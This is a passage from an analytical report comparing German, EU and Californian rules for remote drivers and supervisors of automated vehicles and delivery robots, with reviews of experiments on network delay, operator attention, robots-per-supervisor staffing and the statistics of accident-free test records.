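For this last manoeuvre, the vehicle may use simpler driving functions than German law requires of a highly automated car. Otherwise, a company would have to build something close to a self-driving car before it could drive a car remotely. But the vehicle has to rely on these simpler functions to find a safe place when nobody can help it.

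The regulation also does not state how many seconds the signal must be interrupted before the connection counts as lost. It refers only to a loss that is "critical" for remote driving. At 80 km/h, a vehicle travels 22 m for each second the system waits for the video to return. If the system waits too briefly, every momentary interruption in the mobile network will make the vehicle stop, endangering the traffic behind.

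Several requirements make a failure less likely or less harmful. The company must make the data transmission redundant, for example by using two mobile networks. The vehicle needs an automatic emergency brake that is functionally separate from the safe-stop system, and on motorways it also needs a lane-keeping assistant. The remote driver and any passengers must each have an emergency stop switch. Before approving an area, the state authority must examine places with poor reception, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, and check the safe stop there under real conditions.

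After a safe stop, the driver may resume only when someone has identified and removed the cause. If the cause is an overloaded mobile network, this could take a while, and it may be quicker to send someone to get in and drive the vehicle away.

### The driver and the control room

Under the StVFernLV, the remote driver is legally the driver whenever they are steering the vehicle or ought to be. Because the definition covers the duty to steer, someone who looked away from the screen before an accident cannot argue that nobody was driving.

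A remote driver must be at least 21 and have held a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for the relevant class of vehicle for three years without a break. The driver must meet the medical standard for carrying passengers, be able to recognise the relevant information on a screen and have no more than three penalty points. The driver must also be an employee of the vehicle's keeper, which rules out staff from an outside control centre. The driver and the equipment must be physically in Germany, and nobody may drive two vehicles at once.

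The keeper trains its own drivers in the causes and effects of latency, video faults, motion sickness, workload, taking and returning control, and driving in different light, weather and traffic. Afterwards, the keeper must check regularly that each driver still drives safely, by accompanying or recording trips or by using a simulator.

For cars and vans, the control room screens must show a forward view of at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. The driver must be able to tell what objects are and where they are moving, even in the dark. The room must reproduce the sounds around the vehicle, and the driver cannot switch them off. Drivers take a breath test before their shift, and a monitoring system checks that they are present and attentive. If the driver stops paying attention, the system first gives a warning, and if the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle makes a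 safe stop.

Research offers only modest support for these choices. Maag, Gary and Neukum studied the selection and training of remote drivers for BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, in *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation* (2025). They found hardly any scientific publications on the subject, so they interviewed 19 experts, compared the rules for other kinds of driving and discussed the results at a workshop. Their recommendations are therefore informed opinion, and they don't show, for example, that a 21-year-old is a safer remote driver than a 19-year-old.

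The regulation matches many of these recommendations, including the minimum age, the penalty points and the eyesight requirement, but it is looser in several places. Maag and colleagues recommend three years of active driving experience, whereas the regulation requires only three years with a licence, which someone can hold without driving. They also recommend a final theoretical and practical examination by someone who did not take part in the training. The regulation requires only that the driver attended the keeper's course. The researchers would limit permission to drive remotely to five years at a time and have remote drivers regularly work in a real vehicle. The lack of an independent examination seems the most serious omission, since a keeper that is short of drivers has a reason to approve weak candidates.

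The data rules require the keeper to record latency and bandwidth throughout every remote drive. The system saves data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after any near miss, accident, lost connection or safe stop, and any case in which latency caused the vehicle to leave its lane. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must receive these data immediately. It can therefore learn of a near miss, provided that the company's system recognises the event as one.

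### The technical supervisor in Germany's autonomous driving law

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has also allowed vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area. Such a vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who provides remote assistance and some remote monitoring. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres but does not steer.

If a driverless shuttle stops behind a broken-down lorry next to a solid white line, it cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule, so it proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the scene. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The shuttle then drives around the lorry by itself. If it detects that the manoeuvre would put someone at risk, it must refuse and make a safe stop.

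The division of work explains why this law has no counterpart to the 0.2-second limit. The vehicle reacts to a child who runs out from behind a lorry, and the supervisor decides only whether passing the lorry is reasonable. The vehicle must request help with "sufficient time reserve", but the manufacturer and the approving authority determine how many seconds that means. It must also stop safely by itself if it loses its radio link.

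The technical supervisor is not legally the driver and does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, so one person can supervise several vehicles, and the act sets no maximum number. The keeper must record when the supervisor approved a manoeuvre, along with latency, bandwidth and the commands that the vehicle received. These records do not show how carefully the supervisor looked at the picture before approving.

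### The supervisory function for autonomous machines

The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies to robots that count as machinery, as most delivery robots do. Where relevant, manufacturers of autonomous mobile machines must build in a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and give it a few commands. The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Robots that manufacturers put on the market before then can stay under the directive, which has no such rule.

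The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must be available only while the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera, and while the machine's protective devices are operational. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and warn of dangerous situations that require intervention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

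This suits a weeding robot in a fenced field, where stopping is nearly always safe, but it suits a delivery robot less well. A delivery robot blocked by scaffolding needs permission for a detour, and it is doubtful whether a detour through a cycle lane counts as a move to a safe position. The manufacturer could let the robot choose the detour, but then the supervisor would have no say in the riskiest decision of the trip.

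The Machinery Regulation is product law, so it governs how the manufacturer builds the machine and contains little on how a company staffs its control room. The supervisory function can be active while nobody is watching, so a machine could meet the EU rule with its supervisor away. The StVFernLV, by contrast, requires the vehicle to stop when the driver leaves the seat. The regulation also sets no response time, no limit on the number of machines per person and no location for the supervisor, so a road permit for a delivery robot would have to add these requirements.

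### California's rules for remote staff

California rewrote its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles sets separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. These requirements apply to vehicles in testing and, under companion rules, to those in commercial service.

A remote driver needs a state permit and three years with a valid licence. The driver may have no more than one violation point, no at-fault accident with an injury and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years. The company must also assess the risk of fatigue, although limits on working hours apply only to remote drivers of heavy vehicles. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence and the company's own training. An earlier version of the rules required a permit for assistants, but the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January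 draft, removed it.

The lighter treatment of assistants makes sense if the vehicle checks all advice before acting on it. German law requires such a check for the technical supervisor's role, but California's definition of an assistant does not. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a junction is clear could cause the same collision as a bad remote driver, so the permit dropped in January would have covered a real risk.

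Since 1 July 2026, California has required remote staff who know the vehicle's situation to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) illustrates the possible need for this rule with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when vehicles of the robotaxi company Waymo stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Companies must also direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

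The 30-second rule applies to a firefighter's call, not to the vehicle's own request for help. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 m in that time. A response within 30 seconds can clear a blocked street but cannot prevent a collision, so the vehicle must be able to operate without help until the response comes.

Remote staff may work abroad, and the DMV confirmed to the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence is valid for this purpose. A Californian inspector cannot make an unannounced visit to a control room in another country.

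### The four models compared

| | Remote driver, StVFernLV | Technical supervisor, Germany | Supervisor, EU Machinery Regulation | Remote staff, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally the driver? | Yes | No | Not addressed; this is product law | Assistants do not drive; remote drivers perform the driving task |
| Robots per person | One at a time | No fixed number | No fixed number | No fixed number; the company explains its staffing |
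| Response time | 0.2 s for picture and command together, otherwise slower driving | "Sufficient time reserve" | None | 30 s for calls from emergency officials |
| Location | In Germany | None fixed in the Road Traffic Act | Anywhere with a direct or camera view | May be abroad |
| Records | Latency throughout; event data from 10 s before to 10 s after | Approvals, commands, latency and events | Mainly software changes and safety-related decisions by software | Staff training, immobilised vehicles, system failures and, in testing, hard braking |

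The rules are stricter the more directly a person controls the machine. That is reasonable as long as the machine can protect people without help. In a test, however, nobody yet knows whether it can, and a supervisor with few legal duties may turn out to be the main safeguard.

### Staffing and the proof of timely intervention

Only the StVFernLV gives a ratio, and it covers the simplest case, with one driver per moving vehicle. It also requires a "sufficient number" of drivers, without a method for calculating it. California asks the company to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available. Neither rule specifies how many robots one person may supervise beyond that simplest case.

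A fixed ratio of robots to assistants would be hard to choose because demand varies so much. If each robot in a fleet of 100 asks for help once every two hours and needs three minutes of attention, the fleet generates 50 requests and 150 minutes of work per hour, which keeps 2.5 people busy on average. Three assistants, or one for every 33 robots, could just about manage. But if a power cut switches off the traffic lights and 60 robots ask for help at once, the last robot waits 57 minutes, so supervision has in effect stopped even though the ratio is the same. A permit should therefore state what happens at peak demand, for instance by requiring that robots without a free assistant be able to wait off the carriageway.

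None of the four models requires proof that the person could have intervened in time. Such proof would have to show that the hazard was visible on the screen, that the person could notice it and choose a response, and that the command could arrive while the robot still had room to stop. The StVFernLV limits transmission delays, which are the easiest part to measure, and requires them to be recorded. It sets no maximum for the driver's reaction time and does not require a record of the video or of where the driver was looking. After an accident, investigators could therefore know that latency was 0.18 seconds but not whether the pedestrian was recognisable on the screen.

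An authority could test the chain directly. On a closed track, engineers would move a dummy into the robot's path when the operator does not expect it and measure the time until the robot starts to brake. If the dummy appears 12 m ahead of a robot that needs 2 m to stop from 2.2 m/s (8 km/h), the operator's reaction and the link's delay can take about 4.5 seconds in total. The operator should be watching the full number of robots, late in a shift, because testing a fresh operator with one screen would reveal little about normal service.

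### Fixed limits or the developer's own justification

A fixed limit is easy to enforce. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can check a latency record to see when a vehicle exceeded 0.2 seconds, without having to understand the company's software. All companies face the same limit, so none can gain an advantage by putting fewer staff in its control room. Small authorities benefit most, since a market town is unlikely to employ anyone who can review a long technical argument about a robot.

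But a fixed number can be wrong for a particular machine. A pavement robot at 5 km/h travels 28 cm in 0.2 seconds, while a lorry at 80 km/h travels 4.4 m. The same limit on delay may force an expensive radio link on the robot while being too lax for the lorry. Fixed staffing ratios have a similar problem, because one person for 20 robots may be safe if each needs help once a day but reckless if each needs it every ten minutes.

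The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the state should not prescribe a single safety standard for automated driving, because no overarching one exists. Each company instead has to explain which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A company can then justify a slow communication link by showing that its vehicle never relies on a fast human response, and it can change its methods without waiting for a new regulation.

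Review is difficult because the company knows far more than the reviewer. The California DMV expects the evidence for a safety case to be highly technical and voluminous, so it asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case rather than for all of the evidence. It can consult outside experts and request more information, but it first has to notice what is missing. For example, a reviewer may find an argument for one assistant per 30 vehicles convincing without noticing that it doesn't address power cuts.

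The case for fixed limits is stronger for a first test, because the company does not yet know how often its robot will need help in that town and has little evidence to justify its own limits. An authority could start by requiring one supervisor per robot, a maximum blind distance in metres instead of a single latency limit for all speeds, and a safe stop that the authority has watched the robot perform on the actual route. After some months, the company will have records of every request, delay and intervention that it could use to argue for letting each supervisor oversee two robots.

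## Experiments on how well people supervise robots from a distance

Authorities can use laboratory experiments to help set limits on delay and on how many robots one person may oversee. Most recent experiments concern remote driving and remote surgery, where a person controls the machine continuously and researchers can easily measure errors. There is much less evidence on how well people watch many robots that seldom need help, which is the job delivery companies want to fill.

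### Delay in remote driving

When a vehicle seems slow to respond because of delay, the remote driver tends to turn the wheel further, and the vehicle overshoots.

*Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (Lim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured how delay affected 20 licensed drivers in a simulator. Each driver completed a double lane change between rows of cones five times at each of seven delays, from 0 to 900 milliseconds (ms). Up to 300 ms, the drivers' distance from the ideal path hardly changed. At 500 ms it was about 60% larger than without delay, and at 900 ms it was more than three times as large. Drivers also hit significantly more cones once the delay exceeded 300 ms. The researchers therefore put the threshold for effective teleoperation at 300 ms, although the path error at 400 ms was not significantly different from the error without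 delay.

The drivers slowed down at first, and their average time on the measured stretch rose from 5.4 seconds without delay to 6.6 seconds at 300 ms. At longer delays they sped up again, and at 900 ms they needed about 5.4 seconds. (The preprint gives 3.36 seconds for all drivers at 900 ms, but its averages for the three groups of drivers work out at 5.36.) Lim and colleagues think the drivers put arrival before safety. Using a simulator may have contributed, because hitting a virtual cone has no real consequences.

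The threshold seems to be similar for smaller robots. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot with a joystick at delays of up to 500 ms. Speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which suggests that the operators were working harder before their driving got worse. The paper proposes a maximum allowable delay of 400 ms, which is odd given that performance declined well below that.

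Drivers often don't notice a delay. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) compares three simulator experiments, with 114 people in total, and a fourth experiment in which 18 people drove a real vehicle on a Swedish test track. The simulator drivers passed through a town and along a country road and met ten staged hazards, including a child who ran out from behind a bus. The researchers told 26 of them how much delay to expect. Of the other 88, only three said they suspected a change in delay, though it reached 239 or 289 ms depending on the experiment. Their driving was hardly worse at the longest delay, but in two of the experiments drivers rated their control of the vehicle lower. In preliminary results from the test track, a delay of 495 ms raised the drivers' ratings of mental demand and effort, and some drivers attributed its effects to the wind.

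A control room therefore cannot rely on drivers to report a slow connection, so the German rule that the screen must show the current latency seems sensible.

Thresholds from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count delay differently. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) added 100 or 300 ms of delay to a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The equipment already took 413 ms to show the driver the effect of a steering movement, so the total delays were roughly 500 and 700 ms. The total delay in their "300 ms" condition was therefore more than twice the 289 ms total in the Swedish experiments.

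The 25 Munich drivers kept nearly the same speed at the longer delay but made more steering corrections. They crashed 2.3 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.6. That range includes both slightly fewer crashes and a large increase, so the experiment neither shows nor rules out an effect on crashes. The heart data are also hard to interpret, because the paper's table shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising with delay, and one should fall when the other rises.

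Germany's 0.2-second limit on latency lies at the lower end of the range in which these studies find worse driving, but the vehicle and the route also matter. *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which four people drove a small electric car around a track over a public 5G network. The average delay was 206 ms, just above the German limit. At 10 km/h the car overshot in the slalom, and all four drivers declined to try 13 km/h with direct steering because they thought it unsafe. The slalom was tight and the steering motor slow, so the result suggests that an authority should test the actual vehicle on the most difficult turn of the planned route. It does not mean that nobody can drive down a straight road at 50 km/h with this delay.

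### Unstable connections and poor video

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that people tolerate small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. A constant delay is easier to anticipate than a changing one, so a driver can learn to allow for it.

A recent experiment on a surgical robot found no such pattern. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, asked eight clinicians and eight engineering students to steer a guidewire, a thin wire that doctors push through blood vessels, through a transparent model of the arteries. They made 480 attempts under 15 network conditions. When the researchers held the delay at 200 ms in each direction and increased its variation from 1 to 80 ms, neither the time taken nor errors rose consistently. This may be because a guidewire stays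 where it is when the operator pauses, while a car in traffic keeps moving.

A longer delay alone also did little harm. 30 of 32 attempts succeeded with a delay of 15 ms in each direction, and the same number succeeded with 300 ms. Poor video was a bigger problem. When the network lost 5% of the data packets, 28 attempts succeeded, but all eight clinicians rated the connection unacceptable. The delay in that condition was 15 ms each way, so a permit that limited only latency would have allowed it. Cutting the bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits per second raised the loss of video packets from 0.01% to about 4.5%, and at 25 megabits the picture froze so badly that the researchers dropped the condition.

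The worst results came from a combination of faults that resembled a satellite link. Only 25 of 32 attempts succeeded, and errors per attempt rose from 0.56 on the best connection to 1.91. Average time rose from 63.5 to 94.3 seconds, though this increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A regulator who reads separate tests of delay, packet loss and bandwidth could underestimate the effect of a congested mobile network, where all three get worse together.

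### Delay in remote surgery

Delay seems to harm fine work most. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), operators moved a simulated robot arm to targets of 2, 4 and 8 cm, and added delay had an especially strong effect in fine tasks. Surgeons need even more precision, and *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* reports on remote suturing at delays from 5 to 900 ms. Without assistance, operators tore the tissue in 2 of 15 stitches at 600 ms and in 7 of 15 at 900 ms.

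Researchers have not agreed on how much delay is safe. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*, a study of stomach surgery on pigs, cites simulator exercises in which remote surgery was feasible with delays below 200 ms and operators failed to complete the task with delays beyond 800 ms. As delay grows, the instrument begins to swing back and forth around its target, much as a remotely driven car swings across its lane.

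Operations on patients stay far from these limits. In a randomised trial, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, round-trip network delays averaged 20 to 48 ms over distances of 1,000 to 2,800 km. The earlier trial *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* measured 38 ms, plus about 41 ms for processing and displaying the video. Good outcomes in such trials are evidence for remote surgery over an excellent link, but they are little evidence of how well a surgeon would operate with a delay of 300 ms, and even less of how well someone could supervise a pavement robot over a crowded mobile network.

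### Remedies for delay

One remedy is a display that uses a model of the vehicle to predict where it should be by now and corrects the late picture to match. Prakash and colleagues tried this on their track, and it did not significantly reduce the steering error in any manoeuvre. Results were better in the suturing study, where operators at 900 ms tore the tissue in 3 of 15 stitches with a virtual model of the robot and in 7 of 15 without it. But with only 15 stitches in each condition, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four even if the aid had no effect.

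In the method that worked on the track, a computer in the car handles the fast part of steering. The remote driver's steering sets a target position further along the path, and the computer works out how to reach it. At 10 km/h, the target is about 2.8 m ahead of the position shown in the picture. The car covers almost 0.6 m of this while the picture travels to the driver and the target travels back, which leaves 2.2 m, or 0.8 seconds of driving, when the target arrives. The computer can also brake if the steering motor cannot keep up.

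This method reduced the car's distance from the ideal line by up to 66%, and a single trial at 13 km/h also went well. The drivers always used it last, so practice may have helped them, but they had also practised before using the predictive display, which brought no improvement. The bigger limitation is that the method helps only with steering, so the driver would still see a child on the road 173 ms late.

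A moving seat, which lets the driver feel the vehicle brake and turn, seems unnecessary at low speed. The German Aerospace Center (DLR)'s *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) found that this motion feedback gave drivers no measurable advantage in slow driving.

### Attention and the time to take over

A supervisor who is not steering has a different problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers of industrial plants automated a task because they considered people unreliable, but then relied on a person to step in when the automation failed. By then the person was out of practice and had no clear idea what the plant had been doing. Bainbridge also concluded from research on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which very little happens for much longer than half an hour. In the 1940s,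 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

The best figures on how long people need to take over come from drivers inside partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a robot at 8 km/h travels 6 m and a car at 50 km/h travels 38 m. The 1,143 cases that vehicle manufacturers reported averaged only 1.14 seconds, presumably because many of those drivers were trained and already watching the road.

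All these figures are probably optimistic for remote supervision. A driver in the car can feel it swerve and look over their shoulder. A remote supervisor may first have to find the right robot among several and work out which way its camera is pointing. The supervisor's command then has to cross the network. An authority would have little evidence for assuming that a distracted supervisor can respond in three seconds.

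Better alarms might help supervisors find hazards faster. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a vest that vibrates on the side from which a hazard approaches. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated car and drone using screens, the vest or both. The hazards were up to three other vehicles or drones, which started about 50 m away and approached at 15 m/s, leaving participants a little over three seconds to notice them. Participants rated their awareness of the situation higher with the vest and did not report a greater workload. They found the drone harder to monitor than the car because hazards could also come from above or below.

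The vest improved the ratings even when the screens were off, which is a reason for caution, because somebody with no picture cannot tell a lorry from a cyclist. The questionnaire measures how aware people feel, and Wang and colleagues cite a comparison that linked its scores more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge. The vest also vibrates only for hazards the robot detects, so it gives no warning when the supervisor matters most, such as when the sensors miss a child.

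*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* used a stricter test. Fifteen licensed drivers took over a simulated car in an emergency through the console of a surgical robot, which gave them a limited view. The researchers combined ratings, performance measures and a "freeze probe", in which they stopped the simulation and asked the drivers what was happening. They also included false alarms, which is useful because a supervisor who gets many of them may learn to ignore alarms.

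Neither experiment is much like an uneventful shift. In the vest study, the hazard came after about ten seconds of driving, too soon for boredom to set in. Maag and colleagues collected expert advice that includes limits on driving time, regular breaks and checks on attention, but it would take an experiment to show whether a break is needed after 30 minutes or after two hours.

### How many robots one person can supervise

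Researchers estimate the number of robots per person with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for controlling drone fleets, describes it as a calculation from the time a robot is active and the time a person spends interacting with it. The usual formula is:

fan-out = time a robot can be left alone / time it needs attention + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works for 27 minutes on its own and then needs three minutes of help. The fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine keep working. After the operator has helped each of those nine for three minutes, 27 minutes have passed and the first robot needs help again.

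The formula leaves out the time the operator needs to understand each new scene. If this takes one minute, each robot needs four minutes of attention and the fan-out falls to 27/4 + 1 = 7.75, so one operator can supervise seven robots.

It also assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. In practice, two may call within seconds of each other, and then none for ten minutes. The table shows the result for one operator if both times vary randomly, with exponential distributions, around the same averages of 27 and 3 minutes. The last column shows what happens if all the robots call at once and each needs three minutes.

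| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Wait for the last robot if all call at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0.7 min | 6 min |
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 min | 12 min |
| 8 | 71% | 3.8 min | 21 min |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 min | 27 min |
| 15 | 98% | 15.9 min | 42 min |

With ten robots, the number the formula recommends, a robot waits six minutes on average for three minutes of help. With five, the operator is idle more than half the time, yet the last robot still waits 12 minutes if a hailstorm stops them all. Robots in the same town share the same weather, mobile network and software, so they can be expected to call for help at the same time, as happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

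Robots that can work longer without help can make this problem worse. If a company uses the full fan-out, the last robot in a simultaneous stop waits as long as a robot can normally be left alone, which is 27 minutes here. Robots that can work for four hours between three-minute requests have a fan-out of 81, and if a snow shower stops all 81, the last one waits four hours. With 16 of these robots, the operator would normally be busy only a fifth of the time, but the last robot would still wait 45 minutes if they all stopped together. A permit's conditions for peak demand should therefore reflect how long a stopped robot can safely stay where it is and how many robots are likely to stop together.

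### Experiments with several requests at once

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), twenty-three young people with no experience of remote control guided between one and four simulated cars through motorway roadworks. All the requests for help in a round arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. Rated workload rose from 5.5 on a 20-point scale with one car to 7.8 with two and 9.5 with four. Participants also missed more requests, and cars waited longer. The cars' paths got only moderately worse. Their average deviation from the middle of the lane was about a third larger with three cars than with one, and slightly smaller with four than with three.

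How people gave instructions made a large difference. Participants could draw a path with the mouse, set individual points or choose between paths the car proposed. Average workload was 9.7 for drawing and 6.1 for choosing, and drawing led to by far the most missed requests when four cars called. In the fan-out formula, a good interface shortens the time each robot needs. But choosing works only if the car can propose a usable path, and a robot may be calling because it has found none.

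Eye tracking also showed that participants hardly looked at the list of waiting requests, since the car they were guiding took most of their attention. A control room could have a second person decide which robot comes next, or let software rank the requests by danger.

The experiment tested a short emergency with four simultaneous requests, so it cannot show how many cars one person could supervise during an ordinary day. Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. The participants wanted a view all around the truck and were unsure when the truck could resume driving. Because the number of trucks was always ten, the results don't show whether five would have been safer.

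### From the laboratory to the control room

Students are easy to recruit, but their performance may be a misleading guide to that of trained staff. Eight non-medical students with no surgical experience performed the simulated suturing in *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability* (Ichihara and Miura, 2025). In the guidewire experiment, packet loss and low bandwidth slowed the clinicians more consistently than the students. Lim and colleagues found that driving experience helped at short delays but made no difference when the delay was so long that the car was out of control. Only four of their drivers had more than ten years of experience, so this finding is a weak basis for a hiring rule.

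Sessions are also much shorter than the eight-hour day a remote supervisor might be expected to work. The roadworks experiment took 80 minutes on average and the vest experiment up to two hours. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cut their programme from ten drives to five after the first participant, because two and a half to three hours seemed too long.

Staged hazards are far more frequent than real ones, and participants learn where to expect them. One of the Swedish drivers reported braking on the last lap wherever a car might appear. Staging hazards at a realistic rate would make an experiment very long. If one occurred every 20 hours, recording 30 responses would take 600 hours of watching.

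People may be more reckless in a simulation because nobody can get hurt, as may have happened at the longest delays in the cone experiment. But a simulation can still upset them. Jernberg and Andersson observed that the child behind the bus distressed some drivers so much that they missed the next event. A supervisor of several robots may be too shaken by a near miss to watch the others, so a control room needs somebody who can take over.

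None of these driving and monitoring experiments followed paid operators through their normal shifts, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a working control room. An authority could make testing this a condition of the permit. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage to check whether security staff are paying attention. A robot company could similarly show recorded hazards on a supervisor's screen, at random times and rarely enough to be a surprise, and log how long the supervisor takes to press stop.

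## How much can be inferred from a small test without accidents

Experiments can help an authority set the conditions of a test, but the decision to expand the test depends largely on its own record. For a small test that went well, that record may be little more than the distance the robots travelled and the fact that they had no accidents. An authority can use statistics to work out which accident rates this record rules out, but it is harder to judge whether the same rates would apply once the test is expanded.

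### The bound for a test without accidents

A robot with an observed accident rate of zero may still have an accident. It is more useful to ask how high its true accident rate could be before a record without accidents would be surprising.

Assume that accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per kilometre. The probability of driving n kilometres without one is then e^(−rn). By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would have given the clean record a chance of less than 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

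highest plausible rate = 3 / exposure

Delivery robots in a Hamburg pilot drove about 3,500 km without a recorded accident. The upper bound on the accident rate is therefore 3/3,500, or one accident per 1,170 km, but a city would find many rates below that bound unacceptable. A robot with an accident every 1,500 km would have had a 10% chance of the same clean record. In Regenstauf, six months without an accident would amount to about 250 km and exclude only rates above one accident per 83 km, or one in every 42 shopping trips.

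The 95% means that a robot at the bound or worse would have at most a 5% chance of finishing the test without an accident. It does not mean that the robot is 95% likely to be safer than the bound, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If 20 companies each tested a robot exactly at the bound, on average one would finish without an accident, and that company would be the most likely to apply for a wider permit.

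If one accident happens, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one accident as well as the probability of none. The condition becomes e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = 4.74 instead of 3. The table continues the Hamburg example.

| Accidents in 3,500 km | Highest plausible rate | Total distance needed to get back to one per 1,170 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one per 1,170 km | 3,500 km |
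| 1 | one per 740 km | 5,540 km |
| 2 | one per 560 km | 7,360 km |
| 3 | one per 450 km | 9,060 km |

After a single accident, the company would therefore need about 2,040 km of further driving without another. The accident would not prove that the robot is dangerous, because even a robot that averages one accident per 68,000 km has a 5% chance of an accident within 3,500 km.

### Why deaths are too rare to count

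*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to fatal accidents. In 2013, road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

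Proving an improvement takes much longer. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. More frequent events require less driving. The zero-event test needs 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, which the fleet could drive in two months, and 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, which it could drive in one month.

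*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model uses a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection applies to the figures in the billions, but not to the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list, disputes the fleet size. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to estimate the death rate to within 20%. Jones calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would need 14 years.

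On Jones's assumptions, 100,000 cars would drive the 275 million miles in about five months. His arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large is no longer a test. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, about 30 people would die in those five months. Counting deaths can confirm the safety of a vehicle already in wide use, but an authority needs some other basis for allowing that use.

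### Minor events, simulation and safety cases

One alternative is to count events that happen more often. The safety engineer Philip Koopman advised San Francisco's transport authority to require reports of injuries, crashes, traffic violations and disruption to emergency services, and wanted it to be able to audit those reports (Koopman, 2023). Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20%. A 3,500 km test could therefore measure the rate of any event that happens at least once every 36 km, perhaps including emergency braking.

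Minor events may be poorly related to serious ones. A company could halve the number of emergency stops by making its robot less sensitive to obstacles, which would probably make it more dangerous. A robot that fails to detect a child doesn't brake, so the failure doesn't appear in the braking log. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on the trend in disengagements, when a human driver takes over. An increase in minor events is a good reason to pause a test, but a decrease is a much weaker reason to widen it.

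Simulation can produce rare hazards on demand. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven about 20 million on real roads. Engineers can also make a hazard artificially frequent and correct the risk estimate afterwards. If a child runs in front of the robot at one crossing in 10,000, and the robot hits the child in one of every 1,000 simulated encounters, the estimated risk is one collision in 10 million crossings. But this estimate depends on measuring how often children run out on real streets and on making the simulated child move like a real one. The simulation also leaves out hazards that nobody thought of.

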